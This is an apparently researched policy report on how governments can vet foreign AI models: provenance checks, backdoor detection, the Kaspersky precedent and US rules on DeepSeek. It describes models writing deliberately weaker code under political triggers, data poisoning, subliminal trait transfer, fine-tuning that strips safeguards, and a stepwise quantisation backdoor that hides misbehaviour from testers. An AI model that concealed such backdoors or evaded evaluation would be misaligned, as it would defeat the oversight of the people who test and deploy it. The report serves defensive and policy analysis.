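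The effect is probably real. Each configuration produced 250 replies, so chance would typically move a rate of 19 percent by only two or three points. But with 121 configurations, a few are likely to stand out by chance, and five attempts at the same task are not fully independent. The overall pattern is therefore better evidence than the Tibet figure alone. CrowdStrike found that changes were especially common with words likely to be sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers* describes a larger program that lacked basic login checks. When the researchers made the same request for a neutral context and place, the program included those checks.

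The result, which VentureBeat called a smoking gun, is good evidence that political context affects the code, but at least two explanations fit the measurements. DeepSeek could have trained the model to sabotage certain groups. Or it could have trained the model to follow Chinese political rules, and the model could have picked up a general hostility towards those groups that also affected its programming. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow subject makes a model behave badly in others.

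CrowdStrike favours the second explanation. According to Cybersecurity Help's *DeepSeek-R1 produces flawed code*, the company thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained its models specifically to write insecure code. The size of the effect fits this view, since a saboteur would gain little from a trigger that leaves nearly three-quarters of the programs without a flaw. But this is a judgement about a saboteur's aims, which the measurements cannot confirm.

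DeepSeek-R1 also planned detailed answers to some requests about Falun Gong in its written reasoning, then refused to give them. VentureBeat describes this as a kill switch, but ordinary training to refuse forbidden subjects could have the same result. An investigator would need access to DeepSeek's training data, internal instructions or staff to tell which explanation is right. More tests of the finished model could show whether the quality of its other work also falls when a request mentions Falun Gong, which would point towards a side effect of training. They could not show what anyone at DeepSeek intended.

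There is no known public evidence that anyone has planted a backdoor in a named commercial AI model. Researchers or puzzle-setters put the documented backdoors into copies of such models. The lack of evidence is only slightly reassuring, because few people have searched the largest models and the available methods miss many backdoors even in small models.

A ministry can act on a result like CrowdStrike's without knowing the motive behind it. It can give a model the same tasks with and without the names of people, places and organisations the ministry deals with, and reject the model if the quality of the work changes too much. This test doesn't require a clean earlier version of the model, because the examiner compares the same model's work with and without the names. It also works on hosted models, but it covers only the words the examiner tries.

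## Tracing where a model came from

In January 2026, South Korean officials had to decide whether companies in a national competition had built their AI models themselves or had started from Chinese ones. The Ministry of Science and ICT ran the competition to make the country less dependent on foreign AI, and gave the teams data and time on government-funded processors. According to Digital Today's *'From scratch' debate shakes Korea's sovereign AI foundation model project*, the competition's rules required a domestic model that the team had developed itself, from the design to the main training, and excluded foreign models that a team had only fine-tuned.

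Five teams were in the first round. By 7 January, outsiders had compared the weights of two entries with those of Chinese models and reported that parts nearly matched.

### Upstage and a misleading similarity score

The Korean company Upstage had entered Solar Open 100B, a model with 100 billion weights. On 1 January, Ko Seok-hyun, head of the startup Sionic AI, alleged that Upstage had derived it from GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu. Ko had compared the two models' LayerNorm weights, which rescale the signals inside each layer, and found a similarity of 96.8 percent in some places, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*.

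Ko used cosine similarity, which treats two lists of numbers as arrows and calculates how closely their directions agree. A score of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means a right angle. LayerNorm weights usually start training at 1 and stay mostly positive, so almost any two lists of them point in broadly the same direction. For example, the lists (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.0, 0.9) have a cosine similarity of 0.987, even though one rises where the other falls.

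Pearson correlation avoids this problem by subtracting each list's average before comparing them. For the two short lists it gives −1, the lowest possible score. Sionic AI, the accuser's company, repeated the analysis this way in *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* and found a correlation of only about 0.01 between Solar and GLM. The company also compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other, in case matching layers were in different positions, and found no matches.

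Two other comparisons showed what correlation to expect from independent and fine-tuned models. Phi, which Microsoft developed independently, had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with Solar at their most similar layer, but a correlation of at most 0.02. INTELLECT-3, which another developer had fine-tuned from GLM-4.5-Air, had a correlation of almost exactly 1 with that model. The fine-tuning had changed more than 90 percent of the LayerNorm weights in the first three layers, but so slightly that the ancestry was still obvious.

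Upstage had responded within a day of the accusation. According to Digital Today, it invited about 70 people from industry and government and showed them its training logs and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at successive stages of training. Its chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, said the disputed weights were about 0.0004 percent of the model. He also said Solar shared only 41 percent of its vocabulary (the fragments into which a model splits text) with the other model, whereas related models usually share more than 70 percent. Ko apologised.

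The corrected comparison removed the evidence of copying, but it covered too few of the weights to prove that Solar was independent. The logs and checkpoints were better evidence because they covered the model's whole history, though Upstage had produced them itself. According to The Asia Business Daily, Ko also alleged that Upstage had reused most of GLM's training code. Upstage replied that developers of such models do not publish their training code, so it could not have reused GLM's. The ministry's experts considered Upstage's incomplete references to other work an ethical shortcoming but let the company continue.

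### The ruling on Naver

The other accusation concerned Naver Cloud, part of Korea's largest internet company. Its entry included a vision encoder, the component that turns pictures into numbers a language model can process. Lee (2026) reports in *Naver Admits Use of Chinese AI Technology in Korea's Sovereign AI Model* that the encoder's weights had a cosine similarity of 99.51 percent and a correlation of at least 98.98 percent with those of an encoder from Alibaba's Qwen family. A correlation that high is very hard to explain unless the two encoders share an origin.

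Naver acknowledged the encoder's origin. It compared the encoder to an optic nerve and the language model, which Naver had trained itself, to the brain. It said it could switch to its own encoder later. Industry sources told The Asia Business Daily that the encoder made up about 12 percent of the model's weights (*Controversy Over 'From Scratch' Standards for Proprietary AI Models*).

On 15 January the ministry eliminated Naver, although its model had passed the performance tests. According to the briefing transcript in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project* (2026), Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung explained that Naver had used existing models' weights "as-is", in a frozen state, for its video and audio encoders. A team could use open-source designs, but it had to clear the weights and retrain them itself.

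Naver's technical report, *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026), instead describes the vision encoder as "unfrozen throughout training", so its weights could change. The audio encoder in a smaller companion model did stay frozen, according to *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026), and its weights originally came from OpenAI's Whisper. The vice minister may have combined facts about the two models. Digital Today's *Government to add one elite team in homegrown foundation model project* reports that the ministry judged Naver to have fine-tuned some of Alibaba's weights, which fits the technical report better. The similarity figures are also consistent with some further training, since INTELLECT-3's weights stayed very close to GLM's after fine-tuning.

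The comparison therefore settled where the encoder came from, but not whether the rules allowed it. Before the ruling, a ministry official had said there were no specific criteria for "from scratch". The ministry later promised more detailed rules, with scores that depend on how much of the training a team did itself.

Naver also fine-tuned a small Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, to score the quality of Korean documents, and used the scores to decide which were good enough for training. The Alibaba model therefore helped determine what Naver's model learned, but comparing the two models' weights would not reveal this, because none of the Alibaba model's weights are in the finished product.

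Kyung-jeon Lee, a professor at Kyung Hee University, argued that officials should care less about whether a company built its model from scratch and more about whether it has the legal right to modify and run it. That is a sensible test of independence from a foreign supplier, but it is less useful for security, because a generous licence does not remove a backdoor. Naver announced its own vision encoder in June 2026 in *Seeing and hearing the field for ourselves* (2026).

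### Ways to check an origin

The Korean disputes involved two kinds of evidence, weight comparison and training records. Other kinds differ in how much help an importing government would need from the supplier.

| Method | What it can show | Main cost | Supplier's cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash and signature | This is the file the supplier released | Minutes of computing | Publishing a hash or signing the file |
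| Weight comparison | Two models probably share an origin | Modest computing and some expertise | None if both models are open-weight |
| Training records | How the supplier recorded the model's development | Expert time | Handing over logs, checkpoints and data |
| Protected hardware | Which model and software ran on a machine | Suitable chips and a way to verify them | Running the model on those chips |
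| Repeating part of the training | The recorded data and program produce the recorded weights | A share of the original training bill | Handing over everything needed to repeat it |

Hashes and signatures identify a file but don't show how the developer made it. A supplier can provide some of that history by signing a statement that lists the file's hash alongside those of the parent model and the training data. If every developer in a line of models did this, a buyer could trace the model back to the original. But each statement would be only as reliable as the company that signed it, and a company could hide a parent model by leaving it out.

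**Weight comparison** is the only method in the table that can expose a hidden ancestor without the supplier's help. A dishonest company could try to defeat a simple comparison by reordering the units inside each layer, which moves the weights around without changing the model's answers. Sionic AI recommends more robust techniques, including REEF, which gives two models the same inputs and compares the patterns of activity inside them, so the order of the units does not matter. Even a perfect match shows only that two models are related, and an investigator needs release dates or other records to establish which came first.

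**Training records** are more convincing when an examiner can check them against each other. It is easier to invent a graph of falling error rates than to produce hundreds of checkpoints that have those error rates. An examiner can run some of the checkpoints on the recorded data to see whether their errors match the log, and look for sudden jumps in the weights that might indicate a substitution. Upstage opened its records because it could have lost its place in the competition. A company that gives its model away has much less reason to open its records to a foreign finance ministry.

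**Protected hardware** would be most useful to the foreign ministry, which rents its model and never sees the file. Manufacturers install a secret key in some processors. When a server loads a model, the processor computes a hash of the weights and software and signs it with this key, a process called attestation. The ministry could then check that it was using the same version the laboratory had tested, without the supplier revealing the weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes attestation as a way to establish that a model is the same in testing and in use. A government could also require attestation during training, but this would not help with models that already exist.

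Anyone who extracts the secret key can forge the signatures. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack that extracted such keys from servers with Intel and AMD processors using equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attack requires physical access to the server, which the supplier of a hosted model has. The processor may also be an import that the ministry has no particular reason to trust. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists untrusted chip suppliers among the severe security problems with this approach, and matching a scanned chip to its design as a problem that still needs research.

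**Repeating part of the training** is the closest counterpart to binary equivalence, the check that British inspectors struggled to carry out on Huawei's software. The examiner starts from one checkpoint, trains on the recorded data with the recorded program, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. An examiner testing an accusation like the one against Upstage would do best to repeat the beginning of the training, where the weights should still be random numbers.

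### How far verified training has come

Processors round numbers slightly differently, and the differences grow over millions of steps, which makes a training run hard to repeat exactly. If the examiner accepts an approximate match, a dishonest supplier can hide small changes within the tolerance. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh addressed this in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) by having the original trainer calculate with extra precision and record how it rounded the numbers that another processor might round differently. An auditor with a different type of processor followed the record and obtained exactly the same weights.

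They demonstrated this on an image model and on a 117-million-weight version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. DeepSeek-V3 has more than 5,000 times as many weights. No outside examiner is publicly known to have verified the complete training of a model that large.

Baker and colleagues describe how governments might eventually check large training runs, using features in the chips, devices that monitor the connections between them, or sensors that measure power consumption. They expect developers could get around these methods until researchers make substantial progress. The problems they leave open include detecting data and code designed to fool an examiner who repeats only part of a run. Scher and Thiergart found that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of research, though inspectors with physical access to a data centre could often work without the missing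 technology.

Staff interviews and whistleblower protections could begin much sooner, because they need no new technology. A single engineer could reveal that a company had built its model from someone else's weights. But it is hard to predict how well these measures would work, and a government usually has little power to protect an engineer in another country.

Baker and colleagues also limit their proposals to work that uses thousands of advanced chips for months. This spares smaller projects intrusive monitoring, but it leaves out most fine-tuning, which is enough to plant a backdoor.

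### What disclosed training data leaves open

The best case for an importing government is a model whose developers have published everything. Apertus comes close. The Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich released it with Switzerland's national supercomputing centre in September 2025. Its developers published the weights, the training program, copies of the model saved during training, and the means to reconstruct the training data. The larger of its two versions has 70 billion weights and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes.

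With Apertus, the finance ministry could check the training without asking anyone's permission. The developers estimated that training the larger version would take about 90 days on 4,096 processors. Repeating 1 percent of that would take about 88,000 processor-hours and cost about $220,000, assuming $2.50 an hour. A government could afford this, and several could share the cost. The ministry would still have to accept a model less capable than the best American and Chinese ones.

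This kind of check is good at exposing a large lie, such as a false claim that the developers started from random weights, but it often misses a small addition to the training data. Suppose a developer divides a training run into 1,000 parts and secretly adds harmful documents to one of them. An examiner who repeats ten randomly chosen parts has a 1 percent chance of picking the altered one.

A small number of malicious documents in the training text can be enough to poison a model. Researchers from Anthropic, UK AISI and the Alan Turing Institute tested this on models of four sizes (Souly and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). About 250 malicious documents were enough for every size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. For the largest model, those documents made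 up 0.00016 percent of the training text.

The trigger only made the models produce gibberish. It is uncertain whether so few documents could plant a behaviour more useful to an attacker, or would work on much larger models. But if the number of documents needed did stay constant, finding them would be very difficult. At 1,000 tokens per document, 15 trillion tokens make up 15 billion documents, so 250 of them would be one in 60 million.

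Repeating the training would not expose the poisoning if the harmful documents were already in the published data. The examiner would reproduce the poisoned model exactly, and it would pass the check.

Published training data is much more useful once someone suspects a problem. If a ministry notices that its model reacts strangely to a phrase, it can search the data for that phrase, much as Anthropic's auditing teams did when they traced their model's odd preferences. It can also find out whether other models were trained on the same documents.

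### What one model can learn from another's answers

Reading every document would still not be enough, because harmless-looking text from another model can carry a trait that no reader would notice. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed any lists that did not follow a strict format, then fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on the remaining numbers. The second model named the owl as its favourite animal about 12 percent of the time before this training and more than 60 percent of the time afterwards.

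The same method passed on harmful tendencies. It generally worked only if the two models had started from the same or very similar weights, because small adjustments then have similar effects in both. Knowing a model's ancestry therefore helps an examiner judge this risk. If a supplier trained its model on text from a closely related model, filtering out objectionable passages may not have removed that model's habits. This is much less of a concern if the two models are unrelated.

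Training one model on another's answers is called distillation. It is common and often legitimate, and developers use it to make smaller or cheaper versions of their own models. But in a joint advisory in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, of distilling American models without permission. The agencies say the companies have collected billions of tokens in millions of exchanges since late 2024, partly through intermediaries that hide the customer's identity. Moonshot, for example, allegedly used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

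If this is right, Chinese developers train on answers from American models, just as Korean developers build on Chinese weights. A government that chose Kimi K3 to avoid American technology would still be using a model trained partly on an American model's answers.

The advisory is less reliable as a precise record of where DeepSeek's models came from. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, and Anthropic didn't release Claude Sonnet 4.5 until that September. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but a buyer could not tell from their list which models were used to train which versions.

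Buyers also have few ways to check such a claim. The student model starts from its own weights, so comparing them with the teacher's would not reveal distillation. Its answers offer only hints. DeepSeek-V3 sometimes identifies itself as ChatGPT, but it could have learned that from the many ChatGPT conversations on the internet. The best evidence is probably in the American companies' records of who sent which requests.

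The agencies recommend that American companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, to make the answers less valuable as training data. The purpose is to protect the companies' work, not to plant backdoors, but a Chinese model trained on those answers could contain errors that an American company introduced on purpose. A ministry in a third country could then import the model without either supplier mentioning the errors.

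### Fine-tuned and compressed copies

Many imported models reach their users through another developer. Of 1,845 models that Korean developers published on the sharing site Hugging Face between January and August 2026, 49.3 percent had a Chinese base, 35.9 percent an American one and 14.9 percent a Korean one, according to *Nearly half of new Korean AI services based on Chinese foundation models* (Lee, 2026). Alibaba's Qwen was the base for 46.8 percent. A certificate for one version of Qwen might therefore seem to cover hundreds of products.

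It would not, because fine-tuning can change the behaviour that the laboratory tested. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi and colleagues removed many of the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless examples also weakened the safeguards, though less. The finance ministry could therefore unintentionally weaken its model's safeguards by training the model on ministry letters.

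Compression looks safer because nobody gives the model new data. Many users round the weights to fewer digits, which is called quantisation, so that the model fits on cheaper computers. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, but only about 35 at 4 bits. Quantisation usually lowers the quality of the model's answers only slightly.

Researchers at ETH Zurich found a way to exploit this rounding (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2024, *Exploiting LLM Quantization*). Suppose the compression program rounds every weight to one decimal place, so that 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3. An attacker could proceed as follows:

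1. Train a model to misbehave, for example by writing insecure code.
2. Work out how far each weight can move without changing its rounded value.
3. Train the model to behave well again, keeping every weight within that range.
4. Publish the full-size model, which now passes its tests.

When the ministry compresses the model, the rounding removes the repair and the misbehaviour returns. Even if the laboratory had examined the full-size version thoroughly and reported its results correctly, the ministry would still be running a harmful model.

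The ministry can prove that a compressed file came from the certified one by running the same compression program with the same settings on the certified file and comparing the hashes. This takes hours at most, and the hashes should match if the program always rounds in the same way. But the attack works even when the compressed file was made correctly from the certified one, so proof of origin cannot replace a new test. As with FIPS 140, the certificate has to name the version that the ministry will run.

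Retesting every derived version in full would be expensive. Brundage and colleagues suggest combining occasional thorough audits with shorter reviews after major changes and automated checks in between. For a fine-tuned model, a laboratory could begin by repeating the original tests and comparing the new weights with the certified ones. It can make that comparison only if the developer discloses which model the new one was built from, or an examiner can work that out from the weights.

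## Deciding by the supplier's country

Officials in Seoul traced the origin of models mainly because they wanted a Korean AI industry. Other governments consider origin for security reasons, and exclude a supplier because of the government it answers to, even if nobody has found a fault in its product. The United States published unusually full reasons for one such decision, about antivirus software.

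### Why Kaspersky's safeguards were not enough

In 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security banned the products of Kaspersky, a Moscow antivirus company, from federal networks. It was the first of several American restrictions on the company, according to Sidley's *U.S. Commerce Department Issues First-of-Its-Kind Determination Banning Certain Software Products and Services*. That October, Kaspersky offered to let governments read its source code at special review centres. The first opened in Zurich in 2018, and the company also began moving customer data to Switzerland.

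Antivirus software changes constantly because the company keeps sending out signatures, which are descriptions of newly discovered malware. Inspectors could sensibly read the code of one version to look for a backdoor, but after approving it they would know little about what customers received the following week.

The Commerce Department took up the case in 2021 and, in June 2024, banned Kaspersky from selling antivirus and other security software to anyone in the United States, including private users. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* gives the department's reasons, though its detailed assessment of the safeguards Kaspersky proposed is confidential.

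The argument begins with the laws a supplier must obey. Kaspersky develops much of its software in Russia, where the law requires companies to help the intelligence services, and the company did not dispute this. It offered to change its American staffing and operations, but the department objected that employees in Russia would still have technical access to customers' machines.

That access is extensive because antivirus software runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can inspect everything on the computer. It also reports suspicious files to the company, which can change what it counts as suspicious from one day to the next. Kaspersky replied that its staff in Russia saw only data they could not link to a particular person. The department answered that the company's leaders could change such internal policies at will, and that engineers could get around them by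 designing a weakness into the code. Covington's *Commerce Department Issues First Final Determination and Prohibition Under the ICTS Rule* (2024) points out that none of the possible safeguards would have dealt with that last risk.

Updates gave Russia more ways to attack Kaspersky's customers. Kaspersky could send malware to selected customers, or withhold the signatures that would protect them from someone else's malware. It could also help attackers without changing its own software, by telling them which computers ran a program with a known flaw.

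The department based its published argument on what Russia could make Kaspersky do, not on a proven case of sabotage. It also did not consider how well the software caught viruses to be decisive. It still let Kaspersky sell training, consulting and reports on new threats, which give the company no access to a customer's computer. The department therefore objected to the combination of Russian control and deep access to customers' computers, and neither alone would have led to the same ban.

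### The same argument applied to an AI model

The finance ministry runs a downloaded model and the foreign ministry rents one, but both can follow the same steps. The answers also depend on whether the foreign ministry rents from the developer or from another company that hosts the model.

| Concern in the Kaspersky case | Downloaded model, run offline | Rented from its developer | Rented from another host |
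|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's government can issue orders | Only orders given before the download matter | Orders can change the service at any time | Only orders given before the host obtained the weights matter |
| The supplier has access to the customer's data | No | Yes, to everything in the requests | The host does, and the developer normally does not |
| The supplier controls updates | No | Yes | The host does |
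| Someone built in a weakness beforehand | Possible | Possible | Possible |

The Kaspersky argument applies almost unchanged to a model rented from its developer. The main difference is that the developer sees only what the foreign ministry sends. That difference matters less once the ministry connects the model to its files and e-mail, because the model then needs much of the access that made antivirus software worrying.

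Most of the argument fails for the offline model. Its developer does not know that the finance ministry is a user, so it could not give an intelligence service a list of the ministry's computers. Withholding updates would do little immediate harm, since a model that summarises letters does not become useless in a week, the way antivirus software might.

Someone could still have planted a weakness before the model was published, but the ministry can limit its effects by keeping the model offline and using it only to write summaries for officials to read. A model used this way has less power than most office software.

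The developer also knows its model better than anyone else. The Commerce Department argued that Kaspersky's engineers knew the weaknesses of their own software intimately. An AI developer might know which wording in a taxpayer's letter would make the model disregard its instructions. Publishing the weights reduces this advantage because outsiders can look for the same wording, but they don't have the training data to guide them.

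The Kaspersky case took nearly three years from the Justice Department's request to the decision. If a government examined AI models one by one at this speed, the developer would usually have replaced each model before the government reached a decision. A ban on a company is much easier to administer because it also covers future models, but it means the developer gains nothing from making the next model safer.

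### What the current rules cover

Many governments acted against DeepSeek within weeks of R1's release. Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data in January 2025. Taiwan and Australia barred its products from government systems soon afterwards. South Korea restricted DeepSeek on government computers in February because of concerns about data collection and possible leaks, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). These concerns mostly apply to DeepSeek's own app and online service.

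A US law of December 2025 restricts DeepSeek on intelligence agencies' national security systems. The Emerging Technology Observatory describes the provision as a ban on the DeepSeek application and any successor application or service, with exceptions for research and national security. This wording fits DeepSeek's hosted product better than model weights on an agency's own server.

A 2026 DHS order goes further by requiring civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek products and remove those they have, including other companies' products built on DeepSeek's technology. The order does not cover national security systems or private users. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) gives the release date on the order as 24 July, while Johnson's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (2026) dates the secretary's letter to 26 June. The public learned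 of the order only in October.

Most of the order's reasons apply to only part of what it covers. DHS pointed out that DeepSeek's servers are in China, that Chinese law gives the intelligence services broad access to companies, and that DeepSeek collects personal information from account holders. None of this applies to an agency that runs the weights on its own computers. For that agency, the main reason is DHS's one-sentence statement that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". Johnson notes that some of the privacy concerns could apply to American models too.

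Agencies that want an exception must apply within 60 days of the order's issue and show a compelling need. According to Bot Mutiny, the notice does not make clear when this period began. If it began on 24 July, it ended in September, before the order was public. If it began with publication on 20 October, it runs until 19 December.

DHS used the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which is not limited to suppliers from hostile countries. The first order under the act, in September 2025, was against Acronis, a Swiss software company (Mayer Brown's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion And Removal Order Against Acronis AG*, 2025). A federal appeals court has since relied on a broad reading of the act to uphold the Defense Department's removal of Anthropic, an American company, from its supply chain (Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*).

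The Defense Department also keeps a list of Chinese military companies, and since 30 June 2026 the law has barred it from contracting with them. The list includes Alibaba, which develops Qwen. The Department of Defense's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), a July memo, told contracting officers to treat Alibaba as a Chinese military company, with a temporary arrangement for one provision while a court considered a motion. But a ban on contracts is poorly suited to Qwen, because anyone can download many of its versions without a contract.

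The US General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, issued a policy for AI in new contracts on 1 October 2026. Agencies can use it immediately, before formal rulemaking (Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026)). A bill that advanced in Congress in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026)). Members of Congress proposed a general ban on Chinese models in federal agencies in June 2025, and two House committees were still recommending one in November 2026.

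The European Union's AI Act places the same duties on suppliers wherever they are based. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a separate law that would let the EU restrict high-risk foreign suppliers in critical sectors, beginning with binding rules for mobile networks. These rules would replace the EU's largely voluntary approach to companies such as Huawei, which Britain ordered out of its 5G networks in 2020.

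### Exclude first or test first

The two House committees want to bar Chinese-developed models from federal systems, federal contract work and the riskiest parts of critical infrastructure, with a narrow waiver. In their November 2026 report, they compare these models to equipment from the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small American telephone companies kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The House Homeland Security Committee expects AI models to be harder to trace and remove.

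Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) describes the committees' examples. Airbnb uses customised Qwen models on American computers for customer support, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 interactions a day. Anysphere built the main model in its programming tool, Cursor, on a Moonshot AI model, and this became public only when an outside developer recognised it. DoorDash had made more than trivial use of 25 families of Chinese models. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer, so a search of their contracts would not have revealed that they used these models.

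The committees found that Chinese models can differ in behaviour and security "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". The limits of behavioural tests and backdoor searches support this finding. But the finding also weakens their recommendation to evaluate Chinese models systematically, because a good result would be poor grounds for a waiver. The same limitation applies to American models, so to justify treating the two differently, the committees need a reason to think that a Chinese developer is more likely to have hidden something.

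Such a reason can matter a lot when tests are weak. Suppose a ministry puts the chance of a backdoor at 10 percent for a model from a hostile country and at 0.1 percent for one from an ally. A pass from an examiner like the one in Bulut's pilot experiments, who had no clean version for comparison, would lower each estimate by only about a tenth, so the ministry would still consider the first model roughly a hundred times as likely to have a backdoor. This is probably the best argument for deciding by origin, though it depends on starting estimates that nobody knows how to measure.

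The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argues that widespread use of Chinese models gives the Chinese Communist Party leverage and spreads its ideology and insecure software, even if nobody in Beijing sabotages the models or takes any other action. This argument is strong when an economy depends on one country's models, but it is a weaker reason for a finance ministry to remove a single offline model that it could replace.

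Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an August 2026 article by a former State Department official, objects to banning first. A ban cannot recall weights that companies have already downloaded, and without published evidence it would look arbitrary to businesses and allies. The article recommends the following order:

1. CAISI tests Chinese models soon after release and publishes the results, preferably together with allied institutes.
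2. NIST works with American developers to write standards that any model, foreign or American, could pass or fail.
3. The Commerce Department uses the results to restrict particular developers, models or uses.

NIST's standards would be voluntary at first. The article predicts that large customers will demand them and government contracts will include them later, as happened with NIST's rules for protecting sensitive information at defence contractors. It estimates that regular testing would cost $60 million a year. CAISI had tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, according to the official, but the department's leaders then withheld the results for months.

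The article gives two precedents for the last step. The Kaspersky decision singled out one company, while a January 2025 rule on connected cars banned a category of technology from any supplier under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction. Test results could help define such a category for AI, for example by limiting the ban to models that act as agents. They are less relevant to banning a single company, because the Commerce Department did not rely on the product's performance in its Kaspersky decision.

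A more serious weakness is that the plan lists backdoors among the things a laboratory can measure, alongside jailbreaks and hijacking, and would consider a model safe once it passes. Existing searches for backdoors cannot support that conclusion for a large model with no clean ancestor. The article also predicts that no Chinese model would come close to passing. That may be true of a complete standard, but the public attacks in CAISI's July test never hijacked GLM-5.2, so Chinese developers can evidently meet some of the requirements.

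The article recommends standards that a foreign model could pass, but it also recommends that the United States weaken China's AI developers through export controls and sanctions. Moonshot would have little reason to spend money on passing an American test if it expected sanctions anyway.

Defenders of open models reply that the buyer can inspect them, adapt them and keep all data at home. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told Axios that "open-source models that are excellent should be used", according to Just Security. Nvidia has a commercial interest because it sells the processors that run these models, but independent rankings support his view of their quality. In the latest ranking the House committees reviewed, six Chinese open-weight models placed ahead of the best American one, which came tenth. A government that excludes Chinese models may have to accept a weaker model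 it can run itself, or rent a stronger one and send its data to the supplier.

### How well origin predicts behaviour

A supplier's country is most useful for predicting political slant, because Chinese developers have to satisfy Chinese rules on content. The slant remains when the model is run locally, and it can affect subjects that have little to do with China. Estonia's foreign intelligence service found that DeepSeek-R1 distorted facts about the Baltic states, according to Just Security.

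The article also states that this alignment is deepening with every new Chinese model. CAISI's published scores do not clearly show this, because its scores for DeepSeek and Kimi K2 are not comparable and its later reports focused on other subjects. Kimi K2's answers also differ greatly between Chinese and English, so a buyer can infer little from the developer's nationality about how strong the slant will be in a given language.

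Further training can change a model's political slant without changing where its weights came from. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had fine-tuned to answer questions censored in China. A test of political answers might class this model as American, while a comparison of weights would class it as Chinese. The test is more relevant to someone worried about censorship. Fine-tuning does not reliably remove a planted trigger, so the comparison is more relevant to someone worried about that.

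Some models come from more than one country. When DeepSeek released R1, it also published smaller models made by fine-tuning Llama, a model from the American company Meta, on R1's answers. The original weights came from California, the fine-tuning took place in China, and a European company might now host the result. Cursor's model combines a Chinese base with later American training. A rule on origin has to specify which of these steps counts, as the Korean ministry discovered when it had to rule on Naver's encoder.

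A supplier's country is a poor guide to how well a model resists hijacking. DeepSeek's models and GLM-5.2 are all Chinese, but they performed very differently in CAISI's tests. A ministry can test resistance directly, so it has little reason to guess from the country of origin. Nobody can say how well origin predicts backdoors, because no backdoor has been publicly confirmed in a commercial model from any country.

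A supplier's country directly determines which government can give the supplier orders. For a hosted model, that can matter more than anything in the weights.

### The June 2026 cut-off

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most advanced models. The Commerce Department sent the order, which applied to foreigners inside and outside the United States, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic disabled both models for every customer that day, including Americans.

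It did so because customers of all nationalities shared one cloud service, according to The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*. Anthropic could not quickly tell which of them were foreign nationals. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig concluded from the episode that AI companies and their customers should consider whether they need to check users' nationality.

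Anthropic said that the government cited national security but gave no details. The company understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak (Reuters' *Anthropic disables most advanced AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026)). Two days earlier, someone had published a method on the social network X that supposedly got past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic objected to the government withdrawing a widely used model over such a public demonstration.

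A European foreign ministry could have tested Fable 5 thoroughly, found it excellent and negotiated a good contract, and still have lost the model that evening. The fault that apparently prompted the order would have mattered little to the ministry, because its officials had no reason to jailbreak their drafting tool. But another government considered the fault serious and had legal power over the supplier.

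By October, ENISA had access to advanced Anthropic models, so the loss was not permanent for every European customer. But an ally's government had caused the interruption, and a ministry that has to answer letters every day cannot plan on getting a service back within a few months.

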